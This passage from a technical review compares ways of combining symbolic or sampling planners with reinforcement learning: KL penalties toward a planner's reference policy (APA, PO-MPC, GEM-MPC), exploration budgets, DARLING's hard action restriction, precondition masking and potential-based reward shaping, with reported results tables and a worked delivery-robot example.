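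### How much the tuned model improved on the searches

Gandhi and colleagues compared APA with STaR, which repeatedly samples traces, keeps the correct ones and trains the original model on them until performance stops improving. STaR does not penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy.

| Measure | Before tuning | After STaR | After APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, new inputs | 51.3% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
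| Problems solved, new targets | 49.0% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| States explored per correct trace, new inputs | 75.0 | 66.2 | 64.7 |
| Arithmetic errors per trace, new inputs | 2.25 | 1.93 | 0.67 |

On average, the tuned models did only about as well as the searches, which had solved 57 percent of the training problems. Some of the gain may also come from better arithmetic, which corrects errors the model made in copying the searches rather than mistakes in the searches themselves.

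Two sets of harder problems give better evidence that the tuned models improved on the searches. The models solved about 36 percent of 10,000 training problems that the search had failed to solve when the researchers generated the data. However, each of those problems had been tried with only one of the 12 search strategies, so another might have solved it. The models also solved about 4 percent of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, which they could not have done by perfectly imitating any one strategy.

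Gandhi and colleagues measured fidelity as the overlap between the states the model visits and those each search visits. Before tuning, the overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, so the model was already mixing strategies. After APA, the model was less aligned with the symbolic strategies, despite the penalty. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, saw a similar drift in a small Countdown model trained on depth-first search alone. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than depth-first search did, and its choices resembled that search less than before.

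On Countdown, a model trained with a penalty of this strength and three refreshes could still find solutions that the searches had missed. The results do not show that the penalty was necessary, since STaR improved the model almost as much.

### Models trained on planner output in 2025 and 2026

A search found no recent experiments that train on a planner's output and then keep a cloning or KL penalty of stated weight during reinforcement learning. It covered demonstrations from task-and-motion planners, traces of the A* search algorithm, and search traces for Countdown and Sudoku, but it was too brief to rule such experiments out. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025) keeps a cloning penalty throughout reinforcement learning, but its trajectories do not come from a symbolic planner.

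Two other experiments start from planner or search output and tune with GRPO. This doesn't show whether they kept a KL penalty, because GRPO can be used with or without one. *PilotRL* (2025) gives GRPO's objective with the term β KL(π || π_ref), while *Planner-R1* (2025) uses GRPO without it.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on plans from Probe, a classical planner, for ten PDDL domains. After one pass through the data, 51.9 percent of its plans were valid. They then tuned it using GRPO, with rewards from a program that checks plans, and the share rose to about 80 percent. Their listed GRPO settings include no KL weight. In the Parking domain, the tuned model produced valid plans only 14 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a model that had imitated the planner for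 three passes. They count this as harm from reinforcement learning, but a similar model had reached only 10 percent on Parking after one pass, so the tuned model may have had too little imitation.

The checking program uses the same domain model as the planner. If that domain model omitted the lock on the storeroom door, Probe would write plans that go through the door and the checker would reward them. This kind of tuning can make a language model better at satisfying the domain model, but correcting the domain model's errors requires a reward from the real environment or a more accurate simulator.

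In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how fidelity to A* changes under reinforcement learning. They trained models from scratch on mazes, each paired with an A* trace and the resulting path, and then tuned the models with GRPO. A checker replayed each generated trace to determine whether it was a legal run of A*. Below, trace validity is the share of correct-path answers whose trace is legal.

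| Training and test mazes | Correct paths: before, after tuning | Trace validity: before, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | 79.9%, 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Randomly placed walls | 56.2%, 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |

In the mazes with random walls, the share of answers with both a correct path and a legal trace fell from about 46 percent to 39 percent. The whole improvement came from correct paths with illegal traces. The illegal traces did not correct an error in the plan, because a legal run of A* solves every solvable maze.

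The traces may not have mattered much to the answers. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on traces from other mazes. In the mazes with random walls, such a model found a correct path 89.1 percent of the time before any reinforcement learning, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained on the correct traces. A penalty on every token would keep a model close to the form of the search as well as the path. If the designer cares only about the path, it would make more sense to penalize departures only in the path.

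## A KL penalty toward a numerical planner: PO-MPC and GEM-MPC

Researchers in robot control have kept a KL penalty toward a planner throughout reinforcement learning and varied its weight. Experiments of this kind seem to be missing for symbolic planners. In PO-MPC (Policy Optimization–Model Predictive Control), Serra-Gomez and colleagues use the planner's action distribution as the reference policy and the reverse KL as the penalty. The planner searches a neural-network model of the environment, which the agent trains on its own experience, and uses no facts or operators. It therefore makes different errors from a planner that uses a hand-written domain model.

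### How the planner picks an action

The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI). With PO-MPC's settings, it goes through these steps each time the robot has to act:

1. It draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions. The learned policy supplies 24 of them, and the rest come from normal distributions, one for each step, which are wide at first.
2. The learned model predicts the rewards along each sequence. A value estimate at the end of the sequence stands in for the rest of the episode.
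3. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences and weights each in proportion to exp(score/T). With T = 1, a sequence that scores one point higher counts 2.7 times as much.
4. It resets the normal distributions to the weighted mean and spread of these sequences and draws new candidates. After eight rounds, the robot executes an action from the first distribution. At the next time step, the planner searches again.

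The planner's output is a probability distribution over the robot's own actions, so nobody has to compile it into a policy. Its spread plays the role of ε. If the policy and the planner have the same standard deviation σ, but their means differ by d in one component of the action, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.1 gives a divergence of 2 at the smallest σ that PO-MPC allows, 0.05, and of 0.00125 at the largest, 2. The same difference is therefore penalized more where the best sequences agree than where they don't. A symbolic plan normally has no such measure of confidence. But the sequences can agree on a bad action if the learned model is wrong.

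### Why the policy should stay near the planner

PO-MPC builds on TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested on 104 control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. In both systems, the planner controls the robot during and after training. The learned policy generates candidate action sequences for the planner. It also determines the value estimate at the end of each sequence, which is the expected return if the policy took over from there.

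TD-MPC2 trains the policy to maximize estimated value, regardless of what the planner does. Suppose the delivery robot overestimates the value of a third corridor, C. The policy would take C, but the planner predicts a slow trip and avoids it, so the robot never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. The overestimate still raises the score of any sequence that ends at the entrance to C.

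Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, call this problem policy mismatch. They found that TD-MPC2 overestimated the policy's return by 15 percent for a hopping robot with four action components and by 2,159 percent for a running humanoid with 61. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that collecting data with a planner instead of the learned policy leads to overestimation.

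The penalty in PO-MPC is therefore meant to keep the value estimates accurate. The robot follows the planner at every value of the penalty weight β, and β only affects what the policy contributes to the next plan. The experiments have no direct equivalent of plan fidelity.

### From no penalty to pure imitation

The policy's objective in each state has the same form as the single-junction objective in the worked example, where β corresponds to the paper's λ. The action values include the penalties in later states, while the planner uses a separate value estimate that excludes them.

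At β = 0, the objective is the same as TD-MPC2's, and as β becomes very large, the policy only imitates the planner. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already tried pure imitation in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC). BMPC's policy performed nearly as well on its own as its planner did, while TD-MPC2's policy performed much worse than its planner on difficult tasks. When they tested why imitation helps, using the better policy to learn the value estimates improved performance, but using it only to suggest candidates did not.

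The reference in BMPC improves during training, unlike a fixed symbolic plan. A better policy gives the planner better candidates and more accurate values, so the planner produces better plans, which the policy is then trained to imitate.

Lin and colleagues combine value and imitation more simply, by training the policy to maximize its estimated value plus β times the average of log π_ref(a), with only a small bonus for randomness. Serra-Gomez and colleagues point out that this amounts to a KL penalty plus a second penalty on randomness. Without the small bonus, the delivery robot would have the same correction threshold as under the KL penalty, but would switch completely from one corridor to the other when Δ crossed that threshold.

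PO-MPC's policy loss divides the KL term and the value term by their recent spread (the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles) whenever that spread exceeds 1, so β is not in units of reward. Serra-Gomez and colleagues describe β = 0.1, 1 and 9 as giving about 10, 50 and 90 percent of the priority to the KL term. These numbers alone are not enough to calculate the correction threshold.

### Outdated plans in the reference

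Rerunning the planner for every training example would be too slow, so these systems store its output in a replay buffer, the agent's record of past experience. A stored plan reflects the model, policy and value estimates from when it was made, so it goes out of date as they improve.

Wang and colleagues rerun the planner for a small sample of stored states at every tenth update. Doing this less often hurt performance considerably, while doing it more often brought no significant gain. PO-MPC reruns the planner in the same way, but it also trains a network to match the stored plans and uses this learned prior as π_ref.

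Comparing the policy with the learned prior instead of directly with the stored plans makes the KL term smaller and less variable. Average returns on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, were about the same, though returns on some tasks were higher. In the derivation by Serra-Gomez and colleagues, the prior reduces the noise in the pull on the policy but leaves the average pull unchanged. They describe this as shielding the policy from outdated plans, but the effect is more limited, because the prior also learns any error that most of the old plans share.

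How the prior combines conflicting plans depends on the direction of the KL divergence used to train it. If two stored plans for the same state have means of −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, fitting the prior with the forward KL gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.51, wide enough to cover both. Serra-Gomez and colleagues say that the reverse KL favors one of the plans, but the formula in their derivation averages the log-probabilities. That gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the prior would be confident in an action that neither plan recommended.

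The reverse fit also weights each plan in proportion to 1/σ², so plans with low variance count more. If the old plan at −0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the new one at 0.5 has 0.2, the prior's mean is −0.44, close to the old plan. These figures assume that the same state occurs twice, which is rare in practice, though a network also averages over similar states. In the experiments, the forward fit helped on a stair-climbing task at low β and hurt on a balancing task that needs precise control, as one would expect from a wider reference.

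Wang and colleagues write BMPC's objective as a forward KL, but Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that the public code minimizes the reverse KL, and they report notable differences in performance between the two. The PO-MPC paper's summary of methods still lists BMPC under forward KL. If every state had one planner distribution, minimizing either KL would make the policy copy it exactly. The two solutions differ when the policy has to reconcile several outdated plans.

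### What happened when the weight changed

Serra-Gomez and colleagues trained each system for a million steps on seven DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, and on the HumanoidBench tasks. The table gives the interquartile mean of five runs, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. PO-MPC used a prior trained with the reverse KL.

| Task | TD-MPC2 (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 9 | BMPC (imitation only) |
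|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, hard | 66 | 62 | 68 | 69 | 58 |
| Balance, simple | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |
| Crawl | 946 | 978 | 984 | 982 | 966 |
| Hurdle | 97 | 221 | 218 | 203 | 196 |
| Maze | 275 | 234 | 347 | 354 | 350 |
| Pole | 142 | 338 | 960 | 908 | 775 |
| Run | 149 | 899 | 907 | 884 | 828 |
| Sit, hard | 245 | 902 | 839 | 914 | 821 |
| Sit, simple | 912 | 919 | 933 | 935 | 932 |
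| Slide | 174 | 451 | 733 | 620 | 314 |
| Stair | 58 | 108 | 326 | 339 | 81 |
| Stand | 886 | 893 | 930 | 932 | 932 |
| Walk | 634 | 834 | 931 | 934 | 932 |
| HumanoidBench, aggregate | 255 | 532 | 723 | 744 | 590 |
| DMControl, aggregate | 886 | 940 | 939 | 938 | 936 |

Serra-Gomez and colleagues conclude that intermediate penalty weights outperform both extremes. On HumanoidBench, β = 1 and β = 9 do so in aggregate, but β = 0.1 does worse than pure imitation. Even a weak penalty more than doubles TD-MPC2's aggregate score, though in the maze it scores below both extremes.

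Results on individual tasks are less uniform. At β = 1, PO-MPC scores higher than both extremes on 10 of the 13 HumanoidBench tasks and one to three points lower than BMPC on the other three (Maze, Stand and Walk). At β = 9, it scores higher than both on 12 tasks and ties with BMPC on Stand. Many of these margins are tiny, and the 95 percent interval for β = 1 lies entirely above those of both extremes on only four HumanoidBench tasks (simple Balance, Run, Slide and Stair) and on no DMControl task. BMPC scores highest on the running dog, at 730, compared with 707 to 728 for PO-MPC.

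The comparison with BMPC also changes more than β. BMPC has no learned prior, and its published version learns the value of states instead of state-action pairs. We therefore can't be certain that β caused the difference between 744 and 590. A better test would be to run PO-MPC with the value term removed and everything else unchanged.

Baseline scores can vary considerably between research groups. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, trained BMPC for three million steps and got a mean return of 613 on simple Balance and 445 on Stair, so PO-MPC's large advantage on these tasks after one million steps may partly reflect faster learning. But despite the longer training, their BMPC scored only 358 on Run and 651 on Walk, well below the 828 and 932 in the PO-MPC paper.

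Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not test PO-MPC, but their results offer some independent support for combining imitation with value. Lin and colleagues' method, which also combines the two, had a higher mean return than both TD-MPC2 and BMPC on 8 of the 13 tasks. The TD-MPC2 results came from public logs of two million steps.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues say that PO-MPC sometimes learns tasks on which the baselines fail, and they name simple Balance, Slide and Stair. They also list HumanoidBench's reference scores, which are 800, 700 and 700 for these tasks. In the PO-MPC sweep, only Slide at β = 1 reaches its reference score. No system comes close to the reference score in the maze or on hard Balance, which Serra-Gomez and colleagues attribute to the amount of exploration these tasks need.

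### How a poor reference lowers the best achievable result

Some of the stored plans are bad, although the sweep treats the planner's output as a useful reference overall. *GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) analyzes the damage using an upper bound on the penalized objective. This bound, β ln Z from the worked example, depends on the reference. For the delivery robot at β = 0.1, a reference that takes the faster corridor B 95 percent of the time limits the value to −3.01, almost the −3 of a perfect policy. The limit falls to −3.30 if the reference takes B 5 percent of the time, and to −3.69 at 0.1 percent. No training method can exceed these limits without changing β or the reference.

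Serra-Gomez and Moerland acknowledge that a higher limit doesn't guarantee a better policy. The limit also includes the KL penalty. With the 5 percent reference, the best policy still takes B almost every time, and nearly all of the drop from −3 to −3.30 comes from the penalty rather than from longer travel time.

### Keeping only the plans that look good

GEM-MPC trains its reference on a stored plan only if the plan's action a_P satisfies

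exp( Q(s, a_P)/β ) ≥ average of exp( Q(s, aᵢ)/β )

where the actions aᵢ come from the current reference. The exponential makes this stricter than a comparison with the ordinary average. If three sampled actions have values of 1, 2 and 3, a stored action needs a value of at least 2.31 at β = 1 and 2.89 at β = 0.1.

The Q-filter for block stacking removes the penalty when the policy's own action looks better than the recorded one. GEM-MPC's rule keeps the penalty and filters the plans used to train the reference. When the rule rejects a plan, the policy is still penalized for diverging from a reference trained on other plans.

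GEM-MPC also has a second policy, which applies the same kind of rule and only imitates the planner. Each policy guides its own MPPI search, and the robot follows the higher-scoring plan. Serra-Gomez and Moerland tested the parts separately on HumanoidBench, with five runs per task. "Replanning" here means rerunning the planner on stored states.

| System | Aggregate score (95% interval) | Training time |
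|---|---|---|
| PO-MPC without replanning | 697.0 (354.5 to 918.5) | 6.4 hours |
| PO-MPC with replanning | 728.0 (431.3 to 918.5) | 14.0 hours |
| GEM-MPC without the rule | 738.9 (391.6 to 929.0) | 8.3 hours |
| GEM-MPC | 762.5 (436.2 to 930.1) | 9.2 hours |
| GEM-MPC with only the penalized policy | 605.0 (273.8 to 868.0) | 7.0 hours |
| GEM-MPC with only the imitating policy | 667.5 (315.8 to 905.2) | 6.8 hours |

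The rule raised the score by 23.6 points, or about 3 percent, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The time saving is clearer, since GEM-MPC did at least as well as PO-MPC with replanning while taking about two-thirds as long. GEM-MPC with only the penalized policy did worse than PO-MPC without replanning, so the second policy seems to matter more than the rule.

During training, the share of stored plans that passed the rule soon fell below half and eventually reached about 20 percent. Serra-Gomez and Moerland suggest that many of the plans that failed had become useless or harmful, but some may have failed because the rule is strict. In the example with three actions, a plan whose action has a value of 2 fails even though that action is as good as the reference's average action. Training on a random 20 percent of the plans would show whether the rule's choice of plans matters.

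The rule also relies on learned values, which Serra-Gomez and Moerland name as a limitation. Because of the exponential, one overrated action can have a large effect. Suppose ten sampled actions are each worth 2, but the critic rates one at 6. At β = 1, a stored action then needs a value of 3.85 to pass, so the rule would reject a plan worth 3. This could be a serious problem on tasks where the values are as inflated as those Lin and colleagues measured.

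Boyalakuntla and colleagues avoid this dependence by using the returns the robot actually received. They add a cloning penalty on the planner's past actions to the method of Lin and colleagues, and give the penalty more weight for actions from high-return episodes. On Hurdle, removing this penalty from the full system reduced the mean return from 466 to 231. However, the standard deviation across three runs of the full system was 200. A high return also does not mean that every action in the episode was good.

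They also found that the best time to introduce the penalty varies by task. Starting it after 750,000 steps instead of 200,000 raised the return from 635 to 805 on the hard sitting task and from 855 to 971 on Crawl, but lowered it from 466 to 414 on Hurdle. They had suspected that starting early hurt performance because the planner was not yet good enough to imitate.

### From a learned model to a written one

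This timing is the reverse of what worked for the rules in H-PPO-SymLoss, where the weight was highest at the start and then fell to zero. Symbolic rules don't improve during training, and they are most useful early on, when the agent has learned little. MPPI starts with an untrained model, so its early plans are poor, but later ones can be worth following closely. The strong results at β = 9 came from a reference that improved throughout training, so they are no reason to use a large weight with a fixed symbolic plan.

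But a better model does not always make a better planner. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that adding planning to a system called MR.Q lowered its performance, even though MR.Q had a more accurate model than TD-MPC2. The paper also shows that a uniform random search over long sequences is likely to fail even with a perfect model and perfect values, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

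MPPI is also less affected by missing operators. It samples sequences of the robot's basic actions, so it can try a shortcut that no operator describes, at least if the benefit shows up within three steps or in the value estimate.

The bound on the penalized objective applies to any reference policy, including one compiled from a symbolic plan. Symbolic plans can also become outdated if someone corrects the domain model during training. Plans stored before the correction still contain the error, and a network trained to imitate all the stored plans would keep reproducing it. A designer would have to delete those plans or run the planner again.

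GEM-MPC's rule is harder to transfer to a symbolic planner. Once the critic has learned that the locked storeroom door doesn't open, the rule could reject the step of entering the storeroom. In GEM-MPC, later plans can improve because the learned model also changes with experience. A symbolic planner with an unchanged domain model would return the same step, and the rule would reject it again. The reference policy would need something else to use in that state, such as a uniform default.

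Repeated rejections could still help whoever maintains the domain model. If most of them involve the same operator, that operator may well have a missing precondition or a wrong cost. But the plan stays wrong until a person or a repair program changes the domain model.

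## An exploration budget, a hard limit and a reward bonus as alternatives

A KL penalty discourages an agent from leaving its plan by penalizing its policy's distance from a reference policy. A designer can instead limit how far the agent may explore from the planned path, forbid every action outside a set of plans, or add a reward for progress through the plan. Researchers have tried all three methods with faulty domain models or plans. The results differ in which errors the agent corrects and how much of the plan it keeps.

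### A planner that hands over control

*Reducing the Planning Horizon through Reinforcement Learning* (Dunbar, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Plan Compilation Framework, in which a classical planner acts first and a reinforcement learning agent gradually replaces it. The framework's main purpose is to save planning time for an agent that repeats a task from many starting points.

At the start, the system runs the planner in every state and takes the first action of the plan. It keeps a table of action values Q(s, a), in which every entry starts below the lowest possible return. When a trip ends, the system moves the entry for each action it took toward the return that followed. The planned actions soon rank above the untried ones because that return is always higher than the starting value. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every step using the estimated value of the next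 state, would at first rank the planned actions below the untried ones. With all entries equal, a reward of −1 would lower the value of the planned action.

After each update, the system compares the old and new action probabilities in that state using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Once the probabilities stop changing, the system marks the state as learned, and the agent acts there without the planner. The planner can also treat any learned state as a goal, which shortens its searches.

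The agent occasionally starts to explore from a learned state. It then has a budget of

ξ |V(s)|

and each step reduces the budget by the size of the reward it brings. While the budget lasts, the agent follows a second table whose entries start too high, which leads it toward untried actions. When the budget runs out, the agent goes back to its learned values, or to the planner if the state is not yet learned.

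Suppose the planned route from some state takes 40 steps at a reward of −1 each, so V(s) = −40 without discounting. With ξ = 0.05, the agent may explore for two steps. If two of the 40 steps instead have a reward of −100 each, V(s) falls to −238 and the budget rises to about 12 ordinary steps. The budget is therefore largest where the plan has turned out to earn the least reward. A KL penalty does not adjust in this way because it depends only on the action probabilities.

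For the delivery robot, V = −4 at the junction, so ξ = 0.5 allows two minutes of exploration. If corridor B consists of three one-minute stretches separated by junctions, the budget runs out before the last stretch, and a planner with the wrong travel time sends the robot back to corridor A. With ξ = 0.75, the robot can complete the detour. A smaller budget delays the discovery but doesn't prevent it, because the robot can start exploring again inside corridor B once it has learned the states there.

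Unlike β, the quota does not affect which corridor the robot prefers once it knows both values. The robot will then prefer B even if B saves only a little time, but it may need many trips to learn that B is faster. If the table entry for B starts at −100 and each trip through B moves it a tenth of the way toward the observed return, the entry passes −4 after 44 trips. If B saved only six seconds instead of a minute, it would take 66 trips.

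An impossible step, such as entering the locked storeroom, is a more serious problem. As the algorithm is written, the table changes only when the robot reaches the goal or a learned state, so the state at the door never becomes learned and exploration never starts there. The planner keeps returning the same step until something such as a time limit ends the trip. Dunbar and colleagues state the corresponding assumption that the planner can produce a plan that achieves the goal.

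### Results with a wrong model

Dunbar and colleagues tested the correction of plan errors in a maze-like 50 × 50 grid with a fixed goal and random starting points. Walls fill a fifth of the grid, and a quarter of the remaining cells are quicksand. Stepping into quicksand gives a reward of −100, bumping into a wall −5, and any other step −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and sideways otherwise.

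The planner's model has no action costs and assumes that every move succeeds. The planner therefore searches for the shortest route, even if it crosses quicksand. This is the same kind of error as ignoring the crowd in corridor A, because in both cases the steps work but have costs that the model omits.

They used two planners, A* and real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which improves its estimates of the distance to the goal from one trip to the next. The rewards below are approximate averages over five runs with ξ = 0.5, taken near the end of 10,000 episodes.

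| System | Reward per episode |
|---|---|
| A* or RTDP alone | −950 |
| Q-learning without a planner | −700 |
| Plan Compilation Framework with A* | −700 |
| Plan Compilation Framework with RTDP | −600 |

With A*, the compiled agent ended no better than Q-learning, but it performed much better at the start. Q-learning received very large negative rewards in its first episodes, while the compiled agent began at the level of A* and dropped only slightly before improving. The version with RTDP performed best in the end, but it lost part of this early advantage because RTDP itself explores at first. Dunbar and colleagues attribute the better final result to that early exploration.

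Planner calls had almost stopped after 750 episodes, so for most of training the plan could influence the agent only through the values the agent had already learned. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the two errors in the model, because the agent had to learn about quicksand and sideways slips together.

In another test, Dunbar and colleagues used A* and set the quota ξ to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. During the first 2,000 episodes, the lower an agent's ξ, the more it earned. By the end, the order had reversed. A low quota kept the agent on routes that reliably reached the goal, but left more of the quicksand routes uncorrected.

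This is the same trade-off that β creates, but the timing differs. Lowering β helps the final policy correct smaller errors even if the agent already knows all the values, whereas raising ξ helps only because the agent finds better routes sooner. With unlimited training, the differences between settings of ξ should therefore shrink. They could not in this experiment, because the chance of starting to explore fell to zero after 8,000 episodes. Dunbar and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with a correct model, where a high quota might only have made training less efficient.

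### Results on standard planning problems

The framework's other tests used three standard PDDL domains and the planner Fast Downward. In Depot, trucks carry crates between depots, and hoists stack them. The 15-Puzzle requires sliding numbered tiles into order, and 15-Blocks requires stacking blocks in a given pattern. Each action had a cost of 1, and training lasted 20,000 episodes.

| Domain | Reduction in states searched | Reward compared with the planner's |
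|---|---|---|
| Depot | 25-fold after 5,000 episodes | equal after 7,500 episodes, then higher |
| 15-Puzzle | 5-fold after 2,500 episodes | about 6% lower at the end, still improving |
| 15-Blocks | 20% after 5,000 episodes | 7% lower, no longer improving |

These domain models are correct, so the tests show little about correcting a wrong model. The quota was also zero, but the agent could still improve on the planner because it chose a random action 10 percent of the time in learned states. It had room to improve because Fast Downward, with the settings used here, does not always find the shortest plan, and its plans in Depot included needless steps that the agent could remove.

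Reward dropped early in training in all three domains. A planner that may stop at the nearest learned state can choose one that lies off the best route to the goal, and the agent then has to learn to avoid the detour. In 15-Blocks, where plans average about 75 steps and are already close to optimal, a loss of 7 percent is about five actions. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that random actions could account for much of that loss. A designer who replaced a good planner in this way would have to accept the loss to get faster decisions.

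### Allowing only actions that belong to some plan

DARLING (Domain Approximation for Reinforcement LearnING) uses a hard restriction. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, compute many plans in advance and let the agent learn from reward which of their actions to take. It works in three steps:

1. The planner finds the length l of the shortest plan and then every plan of length up to μl. All their experiments use μ = 1.5.
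2. A filter discards redundant plans. A plan is redundant if removing some consecutive actions leaves a plan that still works in the domain model.
3. In each state, the agent may choose any action that at least one remaining plan takes there. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy within these limits.

If the agent reaches a state that no plan covers, the planner runs again from there and the system adds the new plans to the old ones.

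The agent can take any allowed action without penalty and cannot take any others. In the terms of the worked example, this is a KL penalty in which the reference gives excluded actions zero probability and β approaches zero. The agent can therefore correct even a tiny error if the better action is in one of the plans, but it cannot take an action outside them, however large the reward.

The tolerance μ allows alternatives to the shortest plan. If corridor A takes four actions in the domain model, the robot may also use a corridor that takes up to six. Travel times don't matter at this stage, so they can be completely wrong in the model. But if corridor B takes seven actions, the robot can never learn to use it, even if each action takes a second and corridor A is full of people.

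Leonetti and colleagues found that, in a 20 × 20 grid with walls and a door, the limit left the agent with 53 of the 400 cells and 106 of the 1,526 possible moves. The shortest plan has 10 steps, and 71 plans have 12 steps.

### Errors that a hard restriction makes permanent

DARLING cannot use an operator missing from the domain model, since no plan contains it. It also cannot use a better action if the model states a precondition that the real environment does not require and that precondition rules out every plan containing the action. Leonetti and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy in the full environment may need an action that the restriction has removed. Their guarantee covers only the best policy that uses only allowed actions.

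They recommend optimistic models, which overestimate what actions can achieve, because including a bad action in the plans does less harm than leaving out a good one. In the grid, their domain model treats the door as open unless the agent has evidence that it is closed. If the door turns out to be closed, the agent loses time there and learns to go elsewhere. DARLING can therefore handle many missing preconditions as long as another allowed route exists.

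The filter makes one kind of missing precondition harder to correct. Suppose the storeroom door needs a key, but the domain model ignores locks. In the model, a plan that fetches the key first is redundant because it works just as well without that step. The filter removes the plan, so the robot can never learn to fetch the key, even though the model has an operator for picking it up. A KL penalty with smoothing would be finite for that action, so the action would remain available.

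### DARLING in a building

Leonetti and colleagues compared DARLING with a planner alone and with reinforcement learning alone. In the grid, the door on the shortest route was closed at first and opened more and more often over 600 episodes, so the best route changed at episode 200. Over the first five episodes, DARLING averaged a reward of about −100, compared with −2,250 for reinforcement learning alone. DARLING switched to the new route at around episode 400, while reinforcement learning alone had still not switched after 800 episodes.

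This difference has the same cause as the long detours in the worked example. To try the new route, the unrestricted agent had to move against its current policy eight times in a row. DARLING had removed the option of turning back, so one random step onto the new route was enough to send the agent along it. A restriction can thus make an alternative easier to discover, provided the plans allow that alternative.

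They also simulated a robot that had to reach a room in an office building while doors opened and closed. When the robot used only the planner and its route went through a closed door, it waited there, replanned and tried the same door again until time ran out. Reinforcement learning alone did not finish the first phase of the experiment in 48 hours of computation. DARLING found the best route in each of the three phases in all ten runs.

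A real robot then worked in the building for about two weeks. In one task, it had to find a person who was often out of his office or had his door closed. The planner alone sent the robot to that office, where it usually waited until the 15-minute limit. With DARLING, the robot learned by episode 60 to visit a colleague who was reliably in his office and ask him. The task then took about two minutes, apart from the occasional random detour. The domain model already included asking one person about another, so learning only changed which of the available plans the robot used.

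On the real robot, the set of plans also depended on computing time. Planning stopped after ten seconds, and Leonetti and colleagues note that such a deadline gives no control over which plans the agent receives. A good plan within the length limit could therefore be missing because the planner had not found it in time.

### Masking actions by their preconditions

Action masking is a weaker hard restriction. It removes actions whose preconditions fail in the current state but leaves every other action available, whether or not it appears in a plan. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with PPO. Their system sets the policy's probability for each action whose precondition fails to 0, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Murari and colleagues avoided a hard restriction by keeping η below 1.

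Applying a mask requires knowing which facts hold, but in many tasks the agent sees only an image. Han and colleagues train a neural network to recognize the facts. The designer supplies the preconditions and the rules that every valid state must satisfy, and the network learns from labels that show only whether a state broke those rules. In one test environment, a Sudoku puzzle shown as a picture, the precondition for writing a 1 in a cell is that its row and column contain no other 1. They report that the agent learned faster than the baselines in all four test domains and broke the rules much less often during training.

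Masking does not keep the agent close to any particular route. In the corridor example, both actions are applicable, so the mask would not affect the choice. If the model is missing a precondition, the mask allows the action and the agent can learn from the failure. If the model includes an unnecessary precondition, the agent can never take the action in the states that precondition excludes. A mistake in recognizing the facts can also block a useful action, and the agent then cannot gather evidence by trying it.

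Han and colleagues also count unsafe and unethical actions as infeasible, so a designer could use a precondition to keep a robot out of a restricted area. As long as the system recognizes the area correctly, the robot will stay out, however large the reward for entering. A KL penalty with a smoothed reference does not guarantee this.

### A bonus that cancels out

Plan-based reward shaping adds reward for progress through a plan. If the delivery robot simply received a bonus each time it reached the storeroom, it could earn more by going in and out than by delivering the parcel. Potential-based shaping prevents this by giving each state a potential Φ(s), such as the number of plan steps completed, and adding

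γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a trip of n steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a trip ends, including at a time limit, the first term is zero. The second term is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so shaping changes all their returns by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

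Suppose the plan has two intermediate steps in corridor A and there is no discounting. The robot gains 1 for each of these steps and loses 2 at the lab, where the potential returns to zero. It gains and loses nothing in corridor B. The returns are still −4 for corridor A and −3 for corridor B, so the best policy takes corridor B, as it would without the bonus. The same holds for any other plan error, provided the agent can take the better action and trains long enough to learn its value.

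Because the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the robot can learn to correct any error in the plan, but it also has no guarantee of staying close to the plan. If the two corridors were equally fast, the robot would have no reason to prefer the planned one after training. It would also enter a restricted area whenever that saved time, unless the original reward discouraged it.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, draw on an earlier result that shaping with a fixed potential Φ is equivalent to adding Φ to the agent's initial Q-values, so the plan changes only where learning starts. They also show that the benefit is sensitive to the agent's initial Q-values. In a 25 × 25 grid, they used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance. An agent whose Q-values started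 at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

### Tests with incomplete and incorrect plans

*Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning in Long-Sequence Tasks* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) compares two ways of turning a plan into a potential. The linear potential grows by the same amount with each completed step, while the exponential potential grows by a constant factor b, set to 32. Neither exceeds the reward for the goal, and both allow the agent to skip steps.

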